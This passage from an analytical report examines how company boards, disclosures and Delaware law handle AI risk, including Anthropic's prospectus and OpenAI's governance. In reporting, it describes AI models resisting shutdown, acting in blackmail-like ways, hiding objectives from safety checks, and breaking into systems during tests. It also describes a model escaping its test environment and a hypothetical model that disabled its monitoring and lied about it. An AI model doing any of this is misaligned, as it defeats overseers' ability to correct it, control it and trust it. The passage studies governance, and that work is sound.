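Neither misalignment nor loss of control is among the answers offered. A director who worried about either could choose "other concern", which only 2% or 3% did, but more than 3% may have been worried.

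PwC's results would look much the same whether 10% of the directors thought loss of control was the greatest danger or none had ever thought about it. Most people who fill in a questionnaire choose the nearest answer on the list, so directors with this concern might choose responsible use or keeping pace. If 57 of the 567 directors held this view and only one in five of them chose "other concern", that would be 11 people, or 2% of all the directors.

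The number of answers allowed also affects the results. In 2025, when directors could give only one answer, 19% chose cybersecurity and privacy. In 2026 they could give up to three, and 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property. The share choosing overreliance on AI rose from about 3%, across two similar answers, to 35%. Directors may have become more worried about both, but the change in format probably accounts for much of the increase. Many directors might rank loss of control second or third, and a question that allows one answer would not record this even if loss of control were an option.

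The same gap appears in PwC's question about whether companies had practised responding to a crisis in the previous year. Of those who answered, 81% had rehearsed for a cyberattack. The list also covered activist investors, natural disasters, fraud investigations and the sudden loss of a chief executive, but not an AI failure. Respondents whose companies had practised shutting down an AI agent could report it only under "other".

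Survey sponsors can change their lists of risks. WTW and its partner law firm added two for WTW's *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2025* (2025). The choice of risks may influence boards as well as the results, because boards read the findings and compare themselves with their peers. Reed Smith, WTW's partner for 2026, says in *What risks are keeping boards up at night?* that earlier findings "helped shape board-level risk thinking". If so, directors are less likely to think of a risk that the sponsors left out the year before.

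*How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) reports that 49% of directors are reviewing which board decisions should remain "human-led" as AI improves. These directors were thinking about AI in their own meetings, for example to analyse board papers, but it would be a small step to ask which decisions should also remain human-led when their companies use AI agents.

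PwC's 2025 survey could easily have included an answer such as "AI systems that pursue goals we did not intend" alongside the eight it offered. PwC published the survey in October, the same month that McKinsey warned technology chiefs in its playbook about AI agents with "poor alignment". Leaving human extinction off a list of company risks is easier to defend, because most directors could do nothing about it and some people will pick a dramatic answer simply because it is there, which would make the results harder to use.

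A separate question about the larger danger, that people will lose control of advanced AI, would work better than another item on the list. A sponsor could ask directors how likely they think this is and give them percentages to choose from, which would avoid the trouble with "potential". It could then ask whether the board has discussed the subject in the past year, and whether anyone outside an AI project has the power to stop it. Directors may overrate their own skills, but a company secretary could check the answers to these last two questions in the minutes.

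Even with better questions, these surveys would reveal little about frontier AI developers. So few people sit on those companies' boards that a sample of 600 directors might include one or two of them, or none. The published results also don't separate them from directors of banks and retailers.

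## Risk disclosures in company filings

Surveys cover only what the sponsor asks and what directors choose to disclose. Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their main risks in documents that directors sign, and false statements in those documents can lead to fines, lawsuits or prosecution. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, but Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, published such a document in October 2026.

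### What a company must tell investors

Each year a listed American company files a report called Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. In one section, the company lists its risk factors, the most significant risks to itself or its shares. Lawyers and finance staff usually write this section. The chief executive, the finance chief, the chief accountant and a majority of the directors must sign the report.

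A company should list a risk in its filing if the risk is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and the size of its effect on the company. Effects on others count only if they create a cost for the company.

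The hypothetical AI developer described earlier, with its 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, shows how much this leaves out. Its shareholders' expected loss was only a thousandth of their stake, which a lawyer could reasonably call immaterial. If the chance were 10%, they would expect to lose a tenth, and any investor would want to know. Whether the danger is material therefore depends heavily on a probability that experts disagree about.

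Human extinction fits the test even less well. The State of AI, a website that discussed the problem before Anthropic published its filing, points out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. Lawyers could argue that extinction is the most material risk anyone has ever disclosed, or that it doesn't belong in a prospectus at all. The second argument has some merit, because extinction would kill investors whether or not they bought the shares, so the risk may give nobody a reason to buy a different company's shares instead.

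### Five years of annual reports

The fullest study of what companies write about AI is *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), from Maastricht University. It analysed more than 30,000 Form 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for the years 2020 to 2024. A program searched the reports for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "AGI", and found about 50,700 different sentences containing them. The researchers checked 385 of the matches by hand and found only two unrelated to AI.

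The share of companies that mentioned AI anywhere in the report rose from 13% to 51% over the five years. The share that mentioned it as a risk rose from 4% to 43%, mostly after 2022. The 2024 figure may be higher among companies that list risks at all, because SEC rules let smaller companies omit the risk section. The passages were short, averaging 2.7 sentences per company.

26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. The researchers suggest that SEC warnings against "AI washing", or exaggerating one's use of AI, may have made companies more willing to list AI as a risk than to promote their use of it. Adding a warning also takes little effort and can help a company if shareholders later sue, so some companies may simply have copied a standard paragraph from their lawyers.

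To find out what the warnings were about, two of the researchers read 444 sentences from 50 companies' reports for 2024. The companies were the ten largest American technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. The two researchers labelled the sentences separately, agreeing on 82% to 95.5% of the labels, depending on the category, and then settled their disagreements.

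| Companies | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 random companies | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 companies new to AI risk | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| All 50 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The researchers present these figures as average numbers of sentences per filing, which can't be quite right. An average of 11 legal sentences across 50 filings would make 550, more than they read. They may have counted a sentence once for each label it received. The proportions are still informative. Legal risk comes first in every group and covers new regulations, the cost of complying with them, lawsuits and intellectual property. Competitive risk comes second and includes the fear of adopting AI too slowly, which consultancies had been encouraging.

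Societal harm accounts for about a fifth of the total, and even that is a generous count. The label covers anything of wider public concern, but the most common examples were criminals using AI for cyberattacks or fraud, and leaks of private data, both of which a company would worry about purely for its own sake. Baker Hughes, which sells technology to the energy industry, warned that attackers using AI would strike more often and do more damage.

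Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used MIT's classification of AI risks to sort the sentences about societal risks. No company mentioned environmental damage, people losing their livelihoods to AI, harm from several AI systems interacting, or the pollution of public information. Nor did any mention dangerous capabilities, which MIT defines as abilities that could let an AI system do harm on a mass scale, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself. These abilities would also make a misaligned system harder to control.

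The researchers acknowledge that they closely read sentences from only 50 companies, all from American filings, and that a keyword search misses some relevant passages. If a company wrote about AI in one sentence and then added "such systems could escape our control" in the next, the program would have picked out only the first. They found broad, standard wording in all three groups but did not measure how much there was. They note that the law requires companies to disclose only risks that are material to the business, and that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from admitting more.

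Earlier research cited in the study found that companies under-reported climate risks until regulators insisted on disclosure, and that SEC guidance led them to write more about cybersecurity, though not necessarily better. If AI follows the same pattern, the dangers omitted from 2024 filings reflect what the SEC had asked for more than what managers believed.

### Large companies since 2023

The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 and 72% in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). These figures come from The Conference Board (2025), which used reports available by 15 August. Its later release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, used data up to December and put the 2025 figure at 83%. Some of the difference probably comes from companies whose financial year ends in summer or autumn, which had not yet filed in August.

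These counts use a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and automation, so they could include a carmaker that disclosed risks from its welding robots. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports that disclosure also rose sharply after 2023 among the 350 large European companies in a similar index, led by finance, industry, communications and IT.

American companies named reputation more often than any other AI risk. It appeared in 38% of their reports, compared with 20% for cybersecurity, according to *Public Company Disclosure of AI Risks Soars* (2025). The Maastricht researchers found few sentences about reputation, but a single sentence is enough to include a company in The Conference Board's 38%. Michael Power's theory of secondary risk would predict reputation's high ranking, but filings are a weak test of the theory because materiality rules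 require companies to describe the harm to themselves.

### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all build advanced AI models and were among the ten technology companies in the Maastricht study. As a group, the ten wrote more about AI risk than the others, and most of them covered all four kinds. But none disclosed dangerous capabilities in its report for 2024.

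In Seoul in May 2024, Google, Microsoft and Meta promised governments that they would define the point at which a model's severe risks became intolerable. But they left dangerous capabilities out of what they told shareholders. The omission wasn't necessarily dishonest. Each company is very large and earns most of its money from other things, and its lawyers may have judged that a remote catastrophe would not change a reasonable investor's mind. Still, a director who learned about AI only from the company's own risk factors would not have learned about these capabilities.

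Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also noticed that the large technology companies tended to attribute AI risk to other people, such as those who supply faulty data or misuse a model. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its AI, a concern about controlling users rather than the model. When the companies discussed faults in their own systems, they usually did so in general or hypothetical terms.

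Some smaller developers and users of AI were more specific. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, said neither it nor the businesses it owns could fully check how an AI system reaches its results. Cognizant, an IT services company, said testing AI for safety, accuracy and bias was complex and expensive enough to reduce its profits.

All these reports predate the incidents of 2026. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have each had to file at least one more since, and may have changed their warnings.

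### Anthropic's prospectus

A company selling shares to the public for the first time must file a prospectus on Form S-1, which a majority of its directors also sign. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in the filing with which Meta went public. Length alone is a poor measure of danger, since Quantinuum, a quantum computing company with no comparable danger to disclose, used 50,400 words.

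More unusually, Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic used "existential" in the same sense as researchers, whereas some guides used it to describe a company being overtaken by its competitors.

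In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic also gave causes, warning that AI systems could do harm on a large scale without human intervention because of "misalignment with human intentions, errors in objective specification, or self-preserving behaviors". These causes cover both badly chosen goals and resistance to shutdown, and most consultancy reports left out the latter. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to avoid being shut down.

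Anthropic also reported real incidents in which four of its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

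Anthropic's models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes the company's warning that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce weaknesses into future models. Anthropic added that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A board that relied on those measurements would have less warning as the models became more capable.

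The filing deals more directly with catastrophic misuse. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It conceded that its safeguards were incomplete and had been circumvented before. It also warned that losses from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Anthropic was describing in itself a problem close to the one in Steven Shavell's work, where a company can do more damage than it could ever pay for.

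In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible while still claiming a great mission. The filing's sentence about humanity supports him, because it says only that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns, not whether Anthropic as a company shares them, and it gives no probability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

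*The State of AI* was half right when it predicted "a translation" of the danger into more conventional risks. Anthropic explicitly named the danger to humanity, but it usually went on to explain how each problem would harm the company. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes a warning that a flaw in one model could spread to its successors and grow in ways that are hard to detect. The consequence stated in the next sentence is that Anthropic would be less able to release advanced and useful models. This doesn't mean that anyone at Anthropic believes this is the worst that could happen, since a lawyer writing for shareholders has to end with the effect on the company.

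Anthropic's prospectus names both misalignment and existential risk and largely keeps their meaning. A prospectus doesn't advise directors, but this one discloses a conflict they will have to manage. Anthropic said its success depended on having the best models, and that these might improve faster than its safety measures. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), which described a draft in September, called the warning extraordinary for a company seeking to profit from the same technology. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it would lose to rivals if it failed.

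Investors were not put off by the risk disclosures. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. At a 10% chance of losing everything, the expected loss on each share would be $8.30, which most buyers would consider important. They may have thought the real chance was much lower, or that the likely profits made up for it. The price doesn't show which, or whether buyers reasoned that staying out would not protect them.

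### Why other developers may write less

Anthropic had unusual reasons to be open about AI risk. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) told investors that it must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) noted that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, had publicly put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10%. The State of AI pointed out that if the prospectus played down the danger, one of the company's own senior researchers would be on record contradicting it.

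Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in a filing of this kind. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had already gone public in June, so by her account its warnings were less extreme. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale that month. Outsiders can't compare its risk factors until it publishes them.

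Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* suggests that Anthropic's wording may influence later filings. If it does, their warnings will be harder to interpret, because a developer that repeated Anthropic's sentence about humanity almost word for word might share the concern, or its lawyers might have decided that omitting it now looked risky. Details that only the developer could know, such as an incident in its own tests, would be better evidence that it had thought about the risk.

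### What a director's signature proves

A majority of Anthropic's directors had to sign the prospectus, so they can hardly claim they weren't told about misalignment or resistance to shutdown. The signatures don't show that the board discussed either risk, because a director can sign 94 pages of risks after a long argument about the contents or after reading only a two-page summary.

The gap is just as wide at companies that use AI but don't develop it. Although 83% of the S&P 500 disclosed AI as a risk, only 22% of the public company directors in Diligent's survey said their board had formal policies on overseeing it, and The Conference Board reported that fewer than 3% of directors had disclosed AI expertise. The samples differ, but many companies have evidently warned shareholders about AI risk without having a formal board policy on it.

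A filing that omits a risk doesn't show whether the board discussed it, either. A board could spend a whole day discussing the risk of losing control of an AI system, decide that the chance was too small to matter to investors, and not mention it in the annual report. The minutes would record the discussion, but companies normally keep them private.

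## Legal analysis of directors' duties

Board minutes sometimes become public when shareholders sue. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, shareholders demanded the company's records and sued its directors for breaching the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up and heed systems that report on a company's central risks. The shareholders alleged that the board's minutes and agendas from between the crashes never mentioned grounding the plane. Shareholders of an AI company could bring a similar suit after a disaster, but it would be much harder to win if the company had broken no law.

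### What Delaware requires

In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Judge William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system that gives them timely information about its legal compliance and business performance. Delaware lawyers call this the Caremark duty. Caremark was a health care company that prosecutors accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all, and its shareholders wanted the directors to cover the loss. A 1963 ruling had said that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage", but Allen read that ruling narrowly.

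Allen thought Caremark's directors would very probably have won, because the company already had an ethics committee, an audit plan and a manual that barred staff from paying for referrals. He approved a settlement that consisted mainly of promises to supervise employees more closely.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the *Caremark* approach to directors' duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) explains that directors can breach this duty either by failing to set up a reasonable reporting system or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it or its warnings.

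Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, that is, that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A director who overlooks a warning on page 300 of the board papers has been careless, but one who tells managers to stop sending safety reports to avoid dealing with them has acted in bad faith. Delaware companies' charters routinely excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that these clauses don't protect a director who consciously disregards the need for oversight.

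Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. He thought a demanding test probably helped shareholders, because it made capable people more willing to serve as directors. In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial. According to a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, it was perhaps the first such case involving a public company director to get that far.

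Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Someone injured by an AI system can't sue the directors for breaching this duty, though they may have a claim under other laws. The duty therefore covers harm to the public only when that harm also costs the company money.

### Ice cream and airliners

In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died after its products became contaminated with listeria. According to the shareholders, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety, and no requirement that managers report on it. Managers had received warnings, but the minutes contained no sign that they had passed these on to the directors, who heard mostly good news.

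The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case against Blue Bell's directors to go ahead. The directors had argued that the company complied with food regulations, but the court said this did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring safety. The D&O Diary says the decision sharpened the standard considerably, while Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) says it did not signal a major change. The test stayed the same, but the court applied it more strictly to a risk central to the business.

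The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no safety committee and that employees had no way to bring safety concerns to the board. Attendance at the board's first call about the first crash was optional. The audit committee discussed the crash during parts of five-minute slots and treated it as a supply chain, factory disruption and legal problem. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay their investigation, and the second crash came weeks later.

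Boeing's lawyers cited slides that called safety an "enduring value", but the judge did not accept slogans as oversight. The chief executive added safety figures to his monthly board report only after the second crash. These covered lost workdays, injuries and near misses, from which the directors could have learned little about whether the plane was safe to fly.

At this early stage, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. They never went to trial because the directors settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports. The settlement covered about 1% of Boeing's own costs, which the company had put at more than $22 billion.

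Michael Power would expect a legal duty like this to produce committees and minutes rather than safety. He would be partly right, because most of what Blue Bell lacked was a committee, a schedule or a report, which a board can supply without making the ice cream safer. But Boeing's directors had plenty of board papers, and the judge looked at whether those papers dealt with passenger safety or with production and profit.

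### Misjudged business risk

Ten years before *Marchand*, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against the directors of Citigroup, a bank that had invested heavily in risky American mortgages. Shareholders said the directors had ignored clear signs of trouble in the mortgage market. The court concluded that the shareholders were complaining about business decisions that had turned out badly.

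The court's reasoning applies to any company that takes risks. A project with a 90% chance of success still fails one time in ten, and people who know it failed tend to exaggerate how predictable the failure was. Punishing directors for such failures would discourage companies from taking sensible risks. So judges ask whether directors informed themselves and decided in good faith, not whether they were right. *In re Citigroup* (2009), by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, calls the decision both the birth announcement and the obituary of a duty to oversee business performance, because the court accepted that the duty existed but made it extraordinarily hard to enforce.

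The same distinction protected the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020, attackers used its updates to get into the networks of thousands of customers, including American government agencies. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* explains that the Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit because they had not shown bad faith. It adds that Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless they ignored warnings in bad faith or the company broke the law.

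### A retailer and a frontier developer

Suppose a retailer with an audit committee and a compliance department gives an AI agent the job of reducing the cost of refunds. The agent starts rejecting valid claims, customers leave, and the retailer loses $30 million. If the directors had never discussed the agent, they supervised it badly, but shareholders who sued them would probably lose, because the board had set up some reporting system and the loss looks like an ordinary business mistake.

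The case changes if the rejected refunds also broke consumer protection law and the head of compliance told the board so in March, even though the agent's misalignment is the same. If the directors understood the warning and let the agent continue until December, shareholders could argue that the directors knowingly allowed the company to break the law.

Suppose engineers at a frontier developer notice during ordinary work that a new model has switched off part of its monitoring and then denied doing so. They tell the head of research, but the company releases the model anyway. The model damages customers' systems, and the company loses $2 billion. The table gives the likely strength of a claim against the directors.

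| What the directors did | If the company broke no law | If it broke a safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Never arranged any reports on model safety | Uncertain | Strong |
| Read the warning and never discussed it | Uncertain, but better if they understood the danger | Strong |
| Debated the warning carefully and approved the release | Very weak | Weak, unless they knew the release was illegal |
| Had a good reporting system, but the head of research hid the warning | Very weak | Very weak |

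The shareholders' best argument is that controlling its models is as central to this company as food safety was to Blue Bell. This argument doesn't obviously require the company to have broken a law, because Allen wanted boards to receive information about business performance as well as legal compliance. However, Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety rules, and the Boeing judge mentioned outside regulation when she explained why safety was so important. According to Stanford Law School, no court has yet decided whether the safety of an AI system can be central to a company in the same way.

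Directors who debate the warning are the best protected from liability. Allen wrote that directors are not liable for a decision a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious", provided they followed a rational process or acted in good faith. This rule makes sense for ordinary business decisions, such as whether to launch a new ice cream flavour, but it is more troubling when people outside the company bear most of the harm.

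In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. If a head of research hid a warning, shareholders might therefore sue him instead of the directors.

Shareholders could not recover damages after a near miss, because they would have lost nothing, or after human extinction, because nobody would be alive to sue. The duty could reduce the risk of extinction only if directors who feared a lawsuit over a smaller disaster set up reports that also revealed signs of a worse one.

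### What lawyers told directors in 2025 and 2026

Pierluigi Matera, a professor of comparative law, thinks AI has changed the evidence more than the duty. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the test is still bad faith, but that algorithms now influence which risks people see. If the agent were misaligned and the retailer's directors relied on its own reports, they might never see a warning and could truthfully say so.

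Law firms mostly presented AI as another subject for the board's reporting system. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* says that scattered supervision by operating staff is not enough and that the board needs a company-wide view of AI risk. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* lists AI oversight first among ten risks for directors and treats it as a compliance and operational matter. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) tells directors to monitor AI particularly when it is a "mission-critical business risk". That phrase combines two ideas that courts have treated very differently. Judges have been strict about safety at the centre of a business and lenient about business risk.

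*Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog article by Robert Maciejko and three colleagues, describes a "clueless board", which leaves AI to the technology chief and reads a two-page update each quarter, and a "FOMO board", which approves projects before controls are ready because it fears missing out. The article connects the clueless board to a failure to set up a reporting system and the FOMO board to a failure to monitor one.

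This is useful advice, but it makes directors' legal position sound worse than it is. A two-page update is a poor reporting system, but the courts ask whether directors made a real attempt to have one. Hurrying to keep up with competitors is usually the kind of business decision that the Citigroup ruling protects. A FOMO board would be in real legal danger if it also ignored evidence that its projects were breaking the law.

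The article opens with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that got out of its testing environment and emailed a researcher. Maciejko and his colleagues ask whether companies' defences are keeping up with such threats. They treat the model mainly as a security risk to companies, and don't ask why it left the test environment or whether its developer could control it. On the usual three questions, they dilute misalignment and leave out existential risk. They do tell boards to decide in advance when to stop a project and, as BCG did, where AI may not operate. They conclude that the real competitive threat is rivals who "will get AI right faster".

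In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ammanath offers five steps based on a Deloitte memorandum, including learning about AI, recruiting a director who knows the subject and giving a committee responsibility for it. She mentions possible harm to society, but none of the steps deals with a catastrophe.

Stanford Law School's article goes much further. It concerns AI systems that can change their own code or training with little human approval, and get better at doing so each time. The article explains that such a system might resist shutdown or mislead the people who check it, and cites Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. It recommends that managers keep records the system can't alter, require human approval for sensitive changes, and report on both to the board. The article therefore treats misalignment as part of directors' legal duties. Its discussion of resistance to shutdown comes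 closer to existential risk than almost any guide for directors, though it doesn't discuss human extinction.

The article's legal argument is weaker. It argues that leaving out monitoring to save money is a deliberate choice, which makes bad faith easier to prove. But companies routinely make deliberate choices to save money, and judges normally defer to those decisions. The article is more convincing about a board whose own staff tell it that a design will make the system impossible to monitor, and which approves the design without asking for any controls.

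### State laws and the EU's AI Act

The new state laws on frontier AI matter to directors mainly because they create legal duties that a developer can breach. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of the first such law. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incidents covered include a model "evading the control" of its developer or user.

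SB 53 mentions directors in only one of its duties. A large developer must let employees who work on these risks report a serious danger anonymously, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. In 2020 the World Economic Forum recommended that companies give employees a confidential route to a director. The engineers in the example could use California's reporting channel to bypass the head of research, and directors who then did nothing could hardly claim they had not been told. But a report made in early January might not reach the board until the end of March, when the model could already be on sale.

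The developer must also tell the state within 15 days if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The engineers noticed the deception during ordinary work, so the company might have to report it.

| Law | When it applies | What it asks of the company's leadership |
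|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Internal governance practices; staff warnings go to officers and directors every quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Internal governance practices |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Internal governance; confidential reporting by staff; an independent audit every year |

The first version of New York's frontier AI law required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) asks them only to describe their "internal governance practices", as California does, so a developer can decide whether its safety framework gives the board a role. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours.

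LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists internal governance among the subjects of Illinois's frameworks too. Illinois is the first state to require yearly compliance audits by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date. An audit could help a board a great deal, because it would not come from the managers who want to release a model. If an auditor found that the company was ignoring its own framework and the directors did nothing, shareholders would have the kind of warning they need to prove bad faith.

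The fines are small for companies of this size. California can charge up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut these limits from $10 million and $30 million. Delaware courts treat an intention to break the law as bad faith, however profitable the plan is, so directors can't lawfully choose to pay a $1 million fine even if following the developer's framework would delay a release and cost the company $100 million.

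A developer can avoid the problem by promising very little in its framework, because California enforces promises that the company itself writes. If the only result of a violation is a $1 million fine, shareholders can recover almost nothing from the directors. Failing to report to California does not prove bad faith either, as Stanford Law School points out. A board whose lawyers never mentioned SB 53 would be in a better position than one that heard about it and ignored it.

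Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, directors face personal liability under the Act if their oversight is lacking. However, the Act's fines for breaching these duties fall on the provider, so a claim against its directors would have to be based on national company law.

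The American state laws may not last in their present form. Alston & Bird notes that in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker rules, shareholders of a frontier developer would again have to argue that safety was central to the business, often without being able to point to a broken law.

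## Boards of companies that build advanced AI

Directors at a few companies could stop a dangerous AI model before its training is finished. Two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have unusual board rules because their founders took the danger AI posed to humanity seriously years before most business writers mentioned it. Fairly ordinary corporate boards oversee Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business.

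### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to its *Our structure*, it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research, and the nonprofit kept control. The subsidiary limited what investors could earn and promised the rest to the nonprofit, much like the windfall clause in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Investors had no vote on who joined the board. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so formally they could make a decision that cost investors everything.

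On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned the same day. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

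The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers found that the old directors had acted within their powers after a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. They also found that the decision did not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that she and her colleagues had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Her account can be reconciled with the lawyers' findings, because directors who see no danger in a particular product may still conclude that they can't supervise safety through a chief executive they don't believe.

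Writers on corporate governance mostly treated the crisis as a lesson in design and communication. The 2024 Fortune article that told directors and managers to agree on whether AI was dangerous was responding to this dispute. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article, opens with the crisis and discusses a mandatory board committee on security and safety for AI startups. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, reached a harsher conclusion in *The Economist* in May 2024, arguing that a company's self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments have to regulate.

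Toner and McCauley's interpretation fits the events better. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but employees' shares were valuable only if the company survived, and Microsoft could offer them jobs. A safety committee would not have changed either fact. But the governance writers were right about communication, because giving employees a specific reason for the dismissal might have persuaded more of them to stay.

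### The safety committee after 2025

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to pursue a stated purpose as well as profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The California Attorney General (2025) and his counterpart in Delaware had reviewed the plan and attached conditions to it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones:

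- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
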